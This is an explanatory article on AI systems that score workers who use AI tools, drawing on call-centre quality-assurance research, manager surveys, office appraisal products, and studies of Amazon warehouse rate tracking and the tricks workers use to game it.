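# AI evaluation of AI-assisted workers and the feedback loops it creates

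## What does it mean for AI to grade AI-assisted work?

AI evaluation of AI-assisted workers means using an AI system to score people who produce their work with the help of an AI tool. It is a recent form of algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor, score, pay or discipline workers, which warehouses and ride-hailing apps practised well before chatbots. The newer technology is the large language model (LLM), a program that learns from a huge body of text to predict the next word and can therefore both write a reply to a customer and assess one. An employer can now use LLMs both to help produce a piece of work and to grade it. Few researchers have studied this arrangement directly, so much of the evidence comes from related research on job applicants, online crowd workers, open-source programmers, and models that grade other models.

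### One reply, from draft to bonus

Customer support already uses AI both to assist workers and to grade their work, so the process is easiest to follow there. Ana, the support agent in this example, is invented, as are her pay and her customer. The systems are modeled on real products, though no employer is known to combine them in exactly this way.

Ana answers chats for a company that sells accounting software. A customer writes that she can't log in. An AI assistant reads the message and drafts a reply with a greeting, an apology, instructions for resetting a password and a friendly sign-off. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied a tool like this using data from 5,172 support agents. It suggested replies in real time, which the agents could send, edit or ignore. On average, they followed 38 percent of the suggestions. Ana notices that the customer mentioned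 a new phone. She guesses that the login code is still going to the old one, so she replaces the password advice with two sentences about moving the code. She leaves the rest of the draft alone.

Later a second AI system, the AI grader, reads the transcript. An AI grader assigns a score or rating to a person's work or conduct. It uses a rubric, a list of questions with points attached to the possible answers. In one such product, documented in Google Cloud's *Quality AI basics*, the score is the points received divided by the maximum possible, leaving out any question that does not apply. If the rubric has ten yes-or-no questions worth one point each, and Ana's chat gets seven "yes", two "no" and one "not applicable", her score is 7/9, or 78 percent. The software averages the scores from her conversations into an overall agent score. If a supervisor overrules an answer, the correction becomes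 an example for improving the grader.

Managers at the firm that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied estimated that bonuses made up roughly 20 to 40 percent of take-home pay, though those bonuses usually depended on chats per hour and resolution rates, not an AI-scored rubric. Suppose Ana's employer does use the rubric, and adds $300 to her $900 in any month when her average reaches 80 percent. She handles 400 chats a month, so one more "yes" on this chat would raise her monthly average by only about 0.03 percentage points. But suppose she lost a point here for failing to restate the customer's problem, and loses it in every chat. If the vendor updates the assistant so that every draft restates the problem, her average rises by 11 percentage points and she gets the bonus without changing how she works.

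This matters in practice because of what real rubrics measure. Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, offers automatic scoring of every ticket on greeting, empathy, spelling and grammar, closing, solution offered, tone, readability and comprehension. A drafting tool can supply most of these. The assistant in *Generative AI at Work* had extra training to favour replies that express empathy. Zendesk's "solution offered" category records whether the agent proposed a solution, not whether it worked. Ana's remark about the phone, the one part of the reply that was her own, could therefore earn the same point as the password advice she deleted.

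### Judges and work

Either the judge or the work may involve AI, which gives four combinations.

| | Unaided work | AI-assisted work |
|---|---|---|
| **Human judge** | A supervisor listens to a call that the agent handled alone | A manager reads a report that a chatbot drafted |
| **AI judge** | Software scores a call that the agent handled alone | Software scores a reply that another model drafted |

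AI evaluation of AI-assisted workers is the bottom-right cell. It resembles LLM-as-a-judge, a technique from AI research, more than the job titles suggest. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) defines LLM-as-a-judge as using one language model to evaluate the output of another, typically against criteria or a rubric. Ana's chat is already partly LLM-as-a-judge, with a person in the middle whose name goes on the result.

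*When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026) lists lower cost and greater consistency among employers' reasons for wanting an AI judge, since a firm can evaluate every worker with the same fixed model. An AI judge can also review more of the work. Human reviewers in contact centres typically audit less than 5 percent of interactions, according to *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026).

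The rows are hard to tell apart in practice. A manager who signs an AI-written appraisal is formally a human judge. People Managing People's *Continuous Performance Feedback Sounds Transformative* describes a line manager at a 2,000-person business who approved the label "strong communicator" because the data seemed complete. Nobody had told the managers that the model behind the label gave weight to meeting attendance.

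### What a grader can look at

Meeting attendance in that story was a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the value the employer wants. Every score is based on proxies, which come from four kinds of evidence.

Activity is what a worker does while working, measured by keystrokes, minutes online or the number of tokens that pass through an AI tool. A token is a unit of text, often a word or part of one, that AI companies use to count and bill usage. Output is what the worker hands over, such as calls, documents or code. Software teams often count output in pull requests, which are code changes submitted for review before they are added to the project. Outcomes are what happens afterwards, such as a sale or a solved problem. Written self-reports are workers' own accounts of their work, such as the paragraph on achievements in a year-end form.

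Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once people are rewarded for raising it. That risk is older than AI, but AI assistance also changes what each kind of evidence shows. A token count shows that somebody used a tool, but not whether it helped. A polished document used to imply some hours of attention, but a model can now produce one in a minute, and it can write the worker's self-report too. Outcomes are more reliable evidence, because a customer either gets into her account or doesn't, but outcome data is sparse and arrives late. For example, the firm in *Generative AI at Work* measured customer satisfaction by surveying a random sample of customers after their chats.

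The choice of measure can reverse a grader's verdict. In that study, access to the assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15 percent on average, with no significant change in customer satisfaction. The most skilled fifth of agents handled slightly more chats per hour, but their resolution rates and satisfaction scores fell by small but statistically significant amounts. A grader using only chat volume would conclude that the tool had made these agents better, while one using only customer surveys would conclude that it had made them worse.

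### The attribution problem

Even a well-chosen measure leaves the question of whose work it measures. A crude sum shows the difficulty:

score = worker's contribution + tool's contribution + grader's taste + noise

The grader's taste is the part of the score it gives for features the employer has no reason to care about. Noise is the part due to luck, such as an easy customer or a model that answers the same question differently on a second run. Ana has a colleague, Ben, who sends the assistant's drafts almost unchanged.

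| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Worker's contribution | 50 | 30 |
| Tool's contribution | 20 | 38 |
| Grader's taste | 6 | 12 |
| Noise | 2 | −2 |
| **Score** | **78** | **78** |

The employer sees only the bottom row. On a day when the assistant is down, and with everything else equal, Ana would score 58 and Ben 40. (Ben's larger taste figure assumes that this grader happens to like the assistant's style, which need not be true of every grader.)

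Evidence suggests that the taste and noise terms are large enough to matter. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues, who work at the contact-centre software company Observe.AI, ran 18 LLMs on 3,000 real transcripts and on altered copies in which only something irrelevant had changed, such as the agent's name or the intensity of an apology. The yes-or-no judgments flipped in 5.4 to 13.0 percent of cases. Adding information about the agent's past performance raised the rate to as much as 16.4 percent, so an old score can influence a new one. Some of those flips are probably random, but a worker who loses a point can't tell whether randomness or an irrelevant detail caused it.

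The worker's contribution often consists of catching the tool's mistakes, which the sum misses by counting the worker's and the tool's points separately. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) gives the accuracy of such work as 1 − p(1 − q), where p is the chance that the AI gets a task wrong and q is the chance that the person catches the error. If the tool errs on 20 tasks in 100, a worker who catches nine errors in ten delivers 98 percent correct work, and one who never looks delivers 80 percent. If the tool improves and errs on only 2 tasks in 100, the figures become 99.8 and 98 percent. The workers catch errors at the same rates as before, but the gap between their scores has shrunk from 18 points to 1.8, which random variation could hide. Paying for accuracy then becomes a poor way to get workers to check the tool's output carefully.

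The boundary between the worker's contribution and the tool's also moves over time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that when software outages cut off the assistant's suggestions, agents who had used it still performed better than they had before adopting it, especially if they had followed its advice closely. They had learned some of what the tool once contributed. So Ben might do better than 40 on the day of the outage, and he would deserve credit for it.

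An employer could reply that none of this matters so long as the customer gets her answer. *What Capital After Labor?* (Shin, 2026) makes a version of that argument. It treats uncertainty about the human and AI shares as an extra measurement difficulty in the economics of employment, and argues that judging output partly offsets this difficulty because the output exists whatever the shares were. That seems right for a single ticket but is much less convincing for an appraisal, which also informs decisions about whom to promote, train or keep. If Ben left, the assistant would still help his replacement, but if Ana left, the employer would lose her ability to spot a misdirected login code.

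There is also a fairness problem. The least skilled fifth of agents in *Generative AI at Work* solved 36 percent more problems per hour with the assistant, while the most skilled fifth gained nothing on that measure. The developers had trained the assistant partly on the conversations of top performers, so some of Ben's 38 points come from earlier work by people like Ana. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ask whether top performers should be paid for the data they provide, and note that later versions of the tool may be worse if the best agents stop writing their own replies.

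Better records would help with some of this. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026) describes a student who types every word of an essay whose central thesis came from an AI. An instructor reading the final text cannot tell. The paper proposes CoTrace, which estimates human and AI contributions from the log of the whole collaboration instead of from the finished text. But *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026), a position paper, argues that such a log cannot determine whether the AI's share ought to reduce a person's professional credit, or who is responsible when an AI-shaped judgment does harm. It also cites findings that AI influences small decisions more than overall direction, and that users do not always recognise this. If so, even a worker's honest account cannot be relied on to show what the AI contributed.

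### Managers who cannot tell

Managers report the same difficulty. In *Performance appraisals*, Kerk (2026) described Singapore managers who, at the start of year-end reviews, struggled to see whose thinking lay behind the work. The article appeared in The Business Times on 25 November 2026 and again on AsiaOne on 4 December. It cites a survey of 200 directors and senior managers at companies with at least 500 staff, 63 percent of whom said it had become harder to gauge an employee's original contribution. That was the highest share in the seven countries surveyed. Of the 87 percent who had already changed how they evaluate staff, 79 percent now put more value on how well someone prompts AI and 75 percent reward how often someone uses it, but only 63 percent give more weight to critical thinking.

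The survey calls for some caution because monday.com, which sells work software, commissioned it, though Nielsen conducted it. AsiaOne's *Performance appraisals* (2026) includes advice from a monday.com executive that companies should make work traceable by showing the brief, the key decisions and the AI's part together, which is roughly what work-management software does. The survey also records what managers believe about their own judgment. It did not test whether they credited the right person when given work of known origin.

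British results from the same seven-country study of 1,701 leaders are milder on this question. *AI has cut daily working time* (Ingham, 2026) reports that 53 percent of British leaders found original contributions harder to evaluate. It also reports that 45 percent of British leaders, and 39 percent of leaders across all the countries, said they had used AI to draft individuals' performance reviews.

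Workers' own accounts suggest that the managers are right. In *The Fabricated Front*, Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra (2026) analysed 1,250 interviews with professionals recruited through crowdwork platforms. They found signs in 38 percent of the interviews of what they call investment opacity, where work that took a lot of labour can't be told apart from work that took little. In those cases, 82 percent of the workers were creating or allowing the confusion and under 6 percent were resisting it. One software developer interviewed "had AI do all the work" while appearing to lead the project. An AI conducted the interviews and another did most of the coding, though two human coders who checked a sample of 50 agreed with it fairly well.

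## Where is AI already scoring employees, and how does the scoring work?

AI scoring of employees is most advanced and easiest to inspect in call centres. Companies were recording calls long before software could make sense of them, but until recently a supervisor had to listen to a recording to judge it. The evidence from offices is patchier, and AI there more often drafts a judgment than makes one.

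### From the recording to the pay packet

A typical system starts with a recording, which speech-recognition software turns into a transcript. Mistakes in the transcript affect every later step. If the software mistranscribes a required warning that an agent read out, the grader won't find the warning in the transcript.

The AI grader then checks the transcript against a rubric. In *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification*, Laskar, Fu and Bhushan TN (2026), who work for the phone and contact-centre software company Dialpad, treat this as a series of yes-or-no questions. Some are about whether the call met a standard of service (one to ten per call), and others are about whether the agent carried out a particular step, such as verifying the caller's identity (two to twenty per call). They tested 22 models, none of which had seen worked examples. The best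 models matched the reference answers 86 to 88 percent of the time, and the weakest about 73 to 75 percent.

Many systems also run sentiment analysis, which gives the emotional tone of a conversation a label such as positive or negative. The analysis may use only the words or also the sound of the voice.

Next the software averages the results over a week or a month. An error rate of 13 percent is probably tolerable for spotting trends across a whole call centre, but it matters more when pay depends on a threshold. Suppose a grader marks 13 percent of met criteria as missed and 13 percent of missed criteria as met. An agent who truly meets 90 percent of the criteria would lose 11.7 points and gain 1.3, for a score of 79.6 percent. That is just below the 80 percent that Ana, the invented support agent, needed for her bonus. The employer could lower the threshold to allow for this, but only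 if it had measured the error rate on its own calls.

Some products attach a confidence level to each answer. Three of the models that Laskar and colleagues tested were right 91 to 96 percent of the time when they gave their answer a probability of 90 percent or more. An employer could accept these high-confidence answers and send the rest to a stronger model or a person.

The last step is to use the score. The systems that Mayilvaghanan and colleagues studied also write coaching notes on an agent's strengths and areas for improvement. Partnership on AI's *AI and Job Quality* describes some employers who used AI call assessment only for coaching and others who fed it directly into performance evaluations. Agents who got the feedback as coaching could take the suggestions that made sense and ignore the rest. In evaluations, the context they needed to do this was often missing, and the software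 can come close to deciding an agent's bonus.

### Twenty calls or four hundred

The usual argument for scoring every conversation is that a small sample is unfair, and the arithmetic supports it. Suppose a supervisor checks 5 percent of Ana's 400 monthly chats, or 20, and Ana passes 80 percent of her chats in the long run. Her pass rate in that sample will typically be off by about 9 percentage points, by chance. If all 400 are scored, the typical chance error falls to about 2 points.

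Scoring every chat does not correct systematic errors. If a grader consistently scores a plain-spoken agent too low, it will do so whether it grades 20 of her chats or 400, and the larger number will make the result look more trustworthy. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues found that explicit instructions to be fair made the models' judgments only modestly more consistent.

Scoring every call can also show managers which problems keep coming up and where agents need training. Pannini and Benassi (2026) acknowledge this benefit in *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* before discussing what the workers think.

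### British call centres

Pannini and Benassi surveyed more than 700 call-centre workers in Britain in November 2025 and interviewed union representatives from eight call centres. In telecoms and finance, 81.3 percent of the agents had their voices constantly recorded. The researchers say this typically includes sentiment analysis, but the figure counts agents who are recorded, so the share scored by AI could be lower.

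The union representatives said that sentiment-related measures could move the variable part of an agent's pay by up to 40 percent. For an agent who earns a fifth of her income in bonuses, that would be up to 8 percent of her total pay, which is still a lot to lose because of a score nobody can explain. Payroll records would be better evidence than interviews with union officials, who are advocates, though the officials do deal with members whose pay has changed.

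Some workers reported that their scores dropped without explanation after the software arrived. Managers and outside developers usually told staff that the software analysed only the technical content of a call. Many representatives doubted this. They suspected that tone counted too, and that the software marked down certain accents or disadvantaged neurodiverse colleagues. The study did not test the software, so these suspicions are unconfirmed. But many managers seemed to have a limited understanding of how the scoring worked, so their reassurances are hard to rely on.

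The AI makes the decision in some of these workplaces and only recommends in others. Some agents can ask a manager to review a badly scored call, while others find such a review hard to get. Feelings about the software were less negative where managers could correct it. If a score enters the bonus formula without further review, the AI has in effect made the decision, whatever the policy calls it. The survey figures do not show how many of the agents also had AI help during their calls.

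Co-op Legal Services, part of the British grocery and funerals group, reportedly uses a system from OpenAI to score client calls about probate, wills and estates. The system assesses more than 50 aspects of each call, produces a percentage score and gives managers pass and fail results, which they use to analyse staff performance. Rose (2026), in *Co-op Legal Services defends use of AI to monitor client calls*, takes these details from a Guardian report based on a whistleblower's account. Tech Times UK's *'You Are Being Watched'* (2026), drawing on the same Guardian story, adds that the monitoring covers dozens of staff and began a couple of months before the report. The company also uses the data to look for ways to improve sales.

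The whistleblower called the system "oppressive and dystopian". Another employee contrasted its coverage of every word with the occasional compliance check. The company replied that reviewing all conversations helps it support and coach staff better, and that it had received no formal complaints. It calls the software a support tool, not a decision-maker. By that description, the AI recommends and a manager decides. Rose mentions no link to pay. The reports document AI grading at the Co-op, but they don't describe an AI tool that helps staff with their calls, so it would be an assumption to call the work AI-assisted.

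### AI on both sides of the call

In a 2025 *Quarterly Journal of Economics* study of customer support, Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe an AI assistant in detail but mention no AI grader. The assistant offered agents two suggested responses at a time, along with links to internal documents, and made no suggestions on topics for which it had too little training data. The firm judged agents by conventional measures, and managers held a feedback session with each agent every week.

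Even so, the assistant steered agents towards roughly what their bonuses rewarded, because the vendor had trained it on past conversations labelled with outcomes such as handling time and successful resolution. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that it shortened the average 43-minute chat by 3.7 minutes and raised the number of chats an agent handled per hour by about 15 percent. Access to the tool alone could therefore move an agent closer to a speed bonus.

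The clearest documented case of a worker whom AI both assists and evaluates is Bahala, a call-centre agent in the Philippines who works for Concentrix, a large outsourcing company. While he talks, an AI "co-pilot" pulls up information about the caller and makes suggestions. Another AI program monitors each of his calls and checks his performance. Bahala told his story to Michael Beltran of Rest of World. Scroll.in republished the report, and the economics blog Marginal Revolution quoted it in *Before AI replaces you, it will improve you, Philippines edition* (2024).

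Bahala finds the co-pilot helpful but says, "I have to please the AI." His calls average five to seven minutes, and he says he can't go beyond that. In his previous job, without an AI program, he took at most 30 calls in an eight-hour shift. He now reaches 30 before lunch, which is plausible because 30 calls of that length take two and a half to three and a half hours. This is one man's account, and his two jobs may have involved different types of calls. It is also unclear from his account whether the monitoring program decides anything or just reports to a supervisor. Beltran spoke to six workers in the industry and a representative of a workers' association, who described targets rising since 2022. Call-centre nurses at the US health company Kaiser Permanente made a related complaint in The Markup's *Kaiser nurses say surveillance of them is undermining healthcare* (2026), saying that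 surveillance tools and AI put speed and cost savings ahead of quality and safety.

Bahala's arrangement is unlikely to be a one-off, because vendors already make AI tools both for helping agents and for monitoring or scoring them. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2026) describes tools in American call centres that track the tone, emotion and content of calls, both to monitor workers and to suggest in real time what they should say. Dialpad's researchers tested their models on choosing a help article for a customer's question and on scoring the agent's call. They tested these tasks separately, so the research shows that one company has models for both, but not that any particular agent is helped and scored by them. In other workplaces, only the help is documented. Fortune (2025) interviewed a trainer at a call centre in Makati City whose "agent assist" listens to calls and gathers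 useful information. The tool helped agents solve problems faster and left them more time to sell.

If the same tool suggests a sentence and then checks whether the agent said something like it, part of the score measures obedience to the tool. An agent who ignores a bad suggestion could lose a point for it, though how often this happens is unknown. Using separate tools for suggesting and scoring might avoid this problem.

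Restaurants may also start using AI to score employees. Tech Times UK reports that Burger King has been piloting an assistant called Patty in employees' headsets at 500 American restaurants. It can detect words such as "please" and "thank you". The company says Patty is meant to help managers understand service patterns and coach staff, not to score anyone for using particular phrases.

### Appraisals in the office

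AI plays a smaller role in office appraisals, at least officially. JPMorgan Chase managers can use an internal chatbot to help write reviews, but the bank's guidelines forbid using it to assign performance scores or make promotion decisions, according to Bloomberg Government's *How to Use AI for Annual Job Reviews While Reducing Bias Risks* (2025). Raconteur reports that Citi and IBM also use in-house tools for year-end appraisals, and cites a Boston Consulting Group finding that drafting with AI can cut review-writing time by up to 40 percent.

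In these cases the AI summarises and drafts and a person decides, though the two roles are less separate than the guidelines suggest. A chatbot that turns a year of notes into four paragraphs selects which incidents to include and how warmly to describe them, and the manager may settle on a rating after reading the result. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, told Bloomberg Government that the risk lies in handing over judgment as well as information gathering. David Walton, a lawyer who advises employers, recommends that managers write their own text first and then use AI to improve it. According to the article, it is unclear how much companies already rely on the software for judgment.

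Headway surveyed 1,000 managers and found that 33 percent had used AI to write feedback or prepare a performance review. TechRadar's *Your boss might be using AI to write your performance review* compares this with 41 percent in a similar survey a year earlier. A real fall would be surprising, and the surveys could easily differ because of the questions or the people asked. The study commissioned by monday.com found a similar figure, 39 percent, across seven countries.

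Much less is known about employees who use AI to write their self-reviews. Raconteur says that JPMorgan lets "staff" draft evaluations with its chatbot, which may or may not include self-reviews. People who use chatbots for their other writing probably use them for self-reviews too, but this is an assumption. If they do, managers may be using chatbots to summarize text that employees used chatbots to expand.

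Rippling, which sells personnel and payroll software, launched an AI product called Talent Signal on 25 September 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rippling Introduces AI-Based Tool to Evaluate Worker Performance* (2024). Rippling's *Meet Talent Signal* explains that the product read engineers' code and support agents' emails and chats from their first 90 days, then gave the manager a "performance signal" with links to examples. It adds that sales calls would follow.

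Josh Bersin's *Can AI Do Performance Reviews?* explains the scoring in more detail. The software knew each employee's job level but not their age, tenure or gender. It looked at measures such as lines of code or closed cases, then at how high performers behaved, and judged others by the same standard. If the best salespeople asked many questions, it would check whether others did too. It could also use the employer's own rubric. It rated each employee as on-track, high-performing or needing attention, ranked them within their team and gave a written explanation. Bersin, who analyzes the personnel-software industry, was enthusiastic about the system and thought it less biased than managers. He offered no test of that claim, and he had appeared on stage with Rippling's chief operating officer at the launch.

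Talent Signal only made recommendations, and Rippling said it would never replace a manager's overall assessment. Whether the workers had AI help is undocumented, and neither description mentions a way to tell an engineer's own code from code an assistant suggested. In an example from Bloomberg Law, Talent Signal encouraged a support agent to acknowledge customers' emotions, and a drafting assistant can supply sentences that do this.

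Talent Signal was still in an early-access programme in April 2025, seven months after its launch, according to Rippling's job advertisement *Product Lead, Talent Signal* (2025). The new hire was to make the product better suited to what engineering and customer-support teams wanted and take it to general release. Rippling also hoped to add signals for speed of work, "presence" and mastery of communication. It is unclear whether the product ever reached general release.

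Mimecast, a cybersecurity company, uses AI to report on how its employees use AI. Stoller (2026), in *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them*, describes custom AI agents that send managers regular reports on each person's AI use and token efficiency, and flag "champions" for praise on team calls. The reports may influence managers, but managers write the reviews and decide how to rate people, taking AI use into account. The company expects employees to use AI, and someone who doesn't adopt what it calls an "AI-native mindset" would tend to be rated as under-delivering.

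Tim Seamans, the Mimecast vice president who described the scheme, says the company cares about the value people create and doesn't reward the amount of use or the time saved. He says bonuses depend partly on company-wide results. The aim is sensible, but value is hard to see, and managers regularly get reports with a figure for each person's token efficiency. They may end up relying on that figure instead of their impression of someone's value. Stoller's account comes from the company's side, so it can't show whether they do.

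### How common is it?

The broadest figures come from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. It surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six member countries, as part of a research programme supported by the German labour ministry. The table shows the percentage of managers whose firms had at least one tool of each kind.

| | Any tool | Instructing workers | Monitoring workers | Evaluating workers |
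|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | 90 | about 90 | about 90 | about 90 |
| **France, Germany, Italy and Spain** | 79 | 69 | 67 | 35 |
| **Japan** | 40 | 25 | 32 | 11 |

These figures cover algorithmic management, which includes software that doesn't use AI. The OECD's definition covers software that only collects data about workers, and "evaluating" includes setting targets and keeping a leaderboard, which a spreadsheet can do. The figures also count firms that have a tool, not workers who get a score from one. Across all the countries, 23 percent of firms had software for rewarding good performance and 14 percent had software for penalizing poor performance.

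One survey item, monitoring what people say in conversations, calls or emails, is closer to call scoring. TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* reports that 55 percent of American firms do this. TUAC represents trade unions at the OECD and wants tighter rules, but the number is from the OECD's own survey.

*1 in 4 European workplaces make decisions with algorithms and AI* (Desmarais, 2025) reports that a quarter of European workplaces use these tools to make decisions that affect employees' working lives, compared with the 79 percent that have at least one tool. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth published results from a 2024 survey of US workers, in which 69 percent reported some form of electronic monitoring and 37 percent reported monitoring of their productivity. None of these figures measures how many people do work that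 an AI both helps produce and scores.

Asking workers may not produce that count either. *Algorithmic management*, from the service-sector union federation UNI Europa, describes a survey of mainly technology and telecoms workers across Europe in which 34 percent did not know whether their workplace used such tools. The respondents are not a cross-section of European workers, but they come from one of the industries where call scoring is most advanced.

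## What did warehouses and gig platforms show about workers scored by software?

Warehouses and gig platforms were scoring workers with software years before LLMs could grade phone calls. Their scores are mostly counts and averages, which are cruder than a call-centre rubric, but researchers and regulators have had longer to see what happens when companies act on them. Amazon's warehouses are the best-documented case.

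### How a scan becomes a warning

Nearly everything in an Amazon warehouse carries a barcode, including the worker's badge. Workers scan their badges to start a shift and then scan items, shelves and bins all day, while software counts the scans and times the gaps between them. *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the US Senate committee that covers health and labor (HELP), explains how Amazon uses those scans to measure individual workers.

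The best-known measure is the rate, the number of tasks a worker completes per hour. Workers told the committee about expected rates of up to 350 items an hour for putting goods on shelves and 450 for taking them off. The rate on one heat-sealing machine was 600 packages an hour, or one every six seconds. That comes to 5,400 in a ten-hour shift with an hour's break. A related measure, takt time, is the average number of seconds between scans. One worker had to keep it at 13 or below, and time spent on stretching, machine faults and trips to the toilet counted towards the average.

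Amazon also tracks "unknown idle time", when a worker is logged off or inactive without what Amazon considers a valid reason. Amazon told the committee that logged-off time counts once it adds up to 30 minutes. If unknown idle time passes an hour in a shift, Amazon records "time off task" as well.

Idle time matters more than the rate for anyone who needs a break. A ten-minute toilet trip takes up about 2 percent of nine working hours, so a worker averaging 13 seconds per scan could make up for it by averaging about 12.8 for the rest of the day. But the ten minutes also count as idle time, and working faster afterwards doesn't remove them. In December 2023 an employee had 48 minutes of unknown idle time and explained that they had needed the restroom several times. The software may have timed the gap accurately, but the manager decided how much of it was misconduct, excusing 14 minutes for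 the walk there and back and issuing a written warning for the other 34.

Each week Amazon compares workers' speed with that of others doing the same job at the same site, and it may discipline the slowest 5 percent. Repeated discipline can end in dismissal, though Amazon told the committee that it dismisses very few people this way. In 2020 the rule applied only to people who were also working at half the expected rate or less, and the committee could not establish whether that condition is still in force. Without it, three people in a group of 60 would always be at risk, even if all 60 doubled their speed.

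Amazon defends this method in its published reply, saying that expectations reflect what the team at a site is actually achieving that week, adjusted for the season and similar factors, so the company asks only for what the vast majority of workers have shown to be possible. This gives workers some protection against targets invented at headquarters. But if most of them speed up, the expectation can rise too, so a speed that is fast enough now may not be fast enough later.

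### Injuries and pace

Amazon's warehouses have a higher injury rate than other warehouses. The table shows injuries per 100 workers, counting only injuries that needed more than basic first aid. It compares Amazon's warehouses with warehouses that have at least 1,000 workers, the comparison group Amazon prefers.

| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Amazon warehouses** | 9.01 | 6.59 | 7.64 | 6.97 | 6.54 |
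| **Large US warehouses** | 5.8 | 5.5 | 6.7 | 6.8 | 5.4 |

The average injury rate for US warehouses of every size was 4.8 in 2023. The Senate HELP Committee objects to comparing Amazon only with other large warehouses because Amazon employs nearly 80 percent of large-warehouse workers, so it is largely comparing itself with itself. Amazon answers that the buildings it includes have 1,400 employees on average, and adds that its delivery operations had a lower injury rate than their industry in 2023, 6.3 against 9.7. Amazon's warehouse injury rate, however, is higher than the average in both comparisons.

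Amazon's better argument is that its US injury rate fell by 28 percent from 2019 to 2023 while deliveries got faster. It says the extra speed came from storing products closer to customers, not from pushing people harder. The table shows the rate falling by about the same amount, but nearly all of the fall happened between 2019 and 2020, and the rate rose again in 2021. Amazon suspended discipline for slowness in March 2020 and brought it back that October. This timing is consistent with discipline causing injuries, but so much else changed in warehouses during the pandemic that annual figures can't show whether it does.

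An internal Amazon study called Project Soteria examined 42 variables and found that injury risk rose with the work rate. At some sites, a worker's risk doubled after a first write-up for slowness. The write-ups may not have caused the injuries, since a worker with a sore shoulder might slow down, get written up and only later report the injury. A pause in discipline provided better evidence because it applied to everyone at once, already injured or not, and Soteria's analysts concluded that it had reduced injuries. They also estimated that every 15 extra hours of flexible time off cut the likelihood of a reported injury by 15 percent. They asked to continue the pause while they studied it further. Leaders refused and asked for ideas that would not hurt productivity.

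Amazon says that its own economists found Soteria flawed and that the company never used it. It also cites a Washington state case in which a judge ruled, after six weeks of testimony, that the state's labor department had not established that the pace of work was hazardous. The ruling survived an appeal and is a serious point in Amazon's favour. The Senate report also has weaknesses, since its 135 interviews were with people who came forward, out of more than 800,000 US employees. But Amazon gave the committee only 285 documents in eighteen months and withheld several of the Soteria reports, so outsiders can't check whether the economists' criticism was fair.

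One small trial suggests that warehouses can be made safer without losing much output. At a Washington warehouse in 2021, Amazon moved pickers, the people who fetch items from storage, to a different job for at least a quarter of each shift. Muscle and joint injuries fell by half. The average picking rate dropped from 300 items an hour to 260 at first, but ended the trial higher than it started. The committee found no evidence that Amazon made this programme permanent, though the company has said publicly that it uses some form of job rotation.

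The high injury rate is well established, and fast, repetitive work seems likely to be part of the cause. It is still unclear how much of the harm comes from the scoring and the threat of discipline, and how much comes from the physical design of the job.

### The French fine

In France, the dispute was about whether Amazon should collect the numbers at all. The CNIL, the French data protection authority, began investigating in 2019 after press reports and employee complaints, according to the law firm Willkie's summary, *CNIL fines Amazon € 32 million for illegally monitoring employees* (2024). At the end of 2023, it fined Amazon's French warehouse subsidiary €32 million. Brussels Signal's *French regulator hammers Amazon with €32 million fine over ‘intrusive staff surveillance’* (2024) reports that the CNIL considered indicators of scanner inactivity illegal and the measure of scanning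 speed excessive. The CNIL also objected to how much of the data Amazon kept.

On 23 December 2025 France's highest administrative court, the Council of State, cut Amazon's fine from €32 million to €15 million and found that some of the real-time productivity tracking was lawful, according to PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring*. People who cite the original decision as proof that Europe bans this kind of tracking are therefore out of date, though the court did not clear the whole system.

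### Playing the rate

*Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) is a two-year study of Amazon warehouse workers, based on three online communities and interviews with 16 people at 16 US sites. Some interviewees had to work out for themselves how the scoring worked. One learned about the scoring when managers mentioned his rate during his first week, and he wondered how they knew it.

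What the workers call "tricks" are mostly ways of raising a rate or stretching a break. They differ a good deal in what they do for the company:

- A worker with ten copies of the same book scans one copy and the shelf ten times in a row, then puts all ten away together. The software registers very fast stowing. The books do reach the shelf, and if the worker has counted correctly nobody loses anything.
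- A picker with a printer on her cart prints the barcodes for items and locations and scans them where she stands. This raises her rate a lot. By her account, it also saves pointless trips back and forth.
- A picker who gets a badly spread-out route logs out for five minutes. The software gives the route to someone else, and the picker logs back in to a better one. Nothing gets done faster, and a colleague's rate suffers.
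- A picker goes to the bathroom with a menu open on the screen, because time spent in the menu doesn't count towards the time since the last scan.

Only some of these tricks are gaming in the strict sense of raising a score without raising the value it is meant to measure. The book trick is arguably just a better way to shelve books, one the official procedure doesn't allow for. Cheon and Erickson suspect that Amazon has little reason to stop such tricks, since most of them keep productivity high.

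Cheon and Erickson explain this with an idea from the sociologist Michael Burawoy, who worked in a factory in the 1970s and became absorbed in a game of beating the piece-rate quota. The game made dull work bearable and gave workers a sense of control. It also got the company more output, and by playing, workers accepted the rules. Similarly, a warehouse picker who fetches light chocolate bars first, to build up a cushion for the popcorn machines later, is gaming the metric but also meeting it. Cheon and Erickson conclude that such workers are both resisting the system and helping it run, which seems right for the picker but less so for the worker who hides in the restroom.

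Managers also influence the figures. When the software records idle time, the worker has to explain the gap, and the manager decides whether to clear it. One interviewee's record wrongly showed an hour-long break. She was believed because she got on well with management, but she said others might not be. Another interviewee described managers hiding hours in the system to make their own throughput figures look better. Managers can therefore correct the software's mistakes, but they can also show favouritism, and a rate that seems to be measured entirely by software may reflect several people's decisions.

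Workers use most of these tricks alone, but some cooperate. One stower would ask a friend at a nearby station to scan an item for him every two or three minutes while he was away, so that the software never registered him as off task. The friend needed about 30 seconds. This worked because the software treats each station as one person and can't detect when one worker scans for another.

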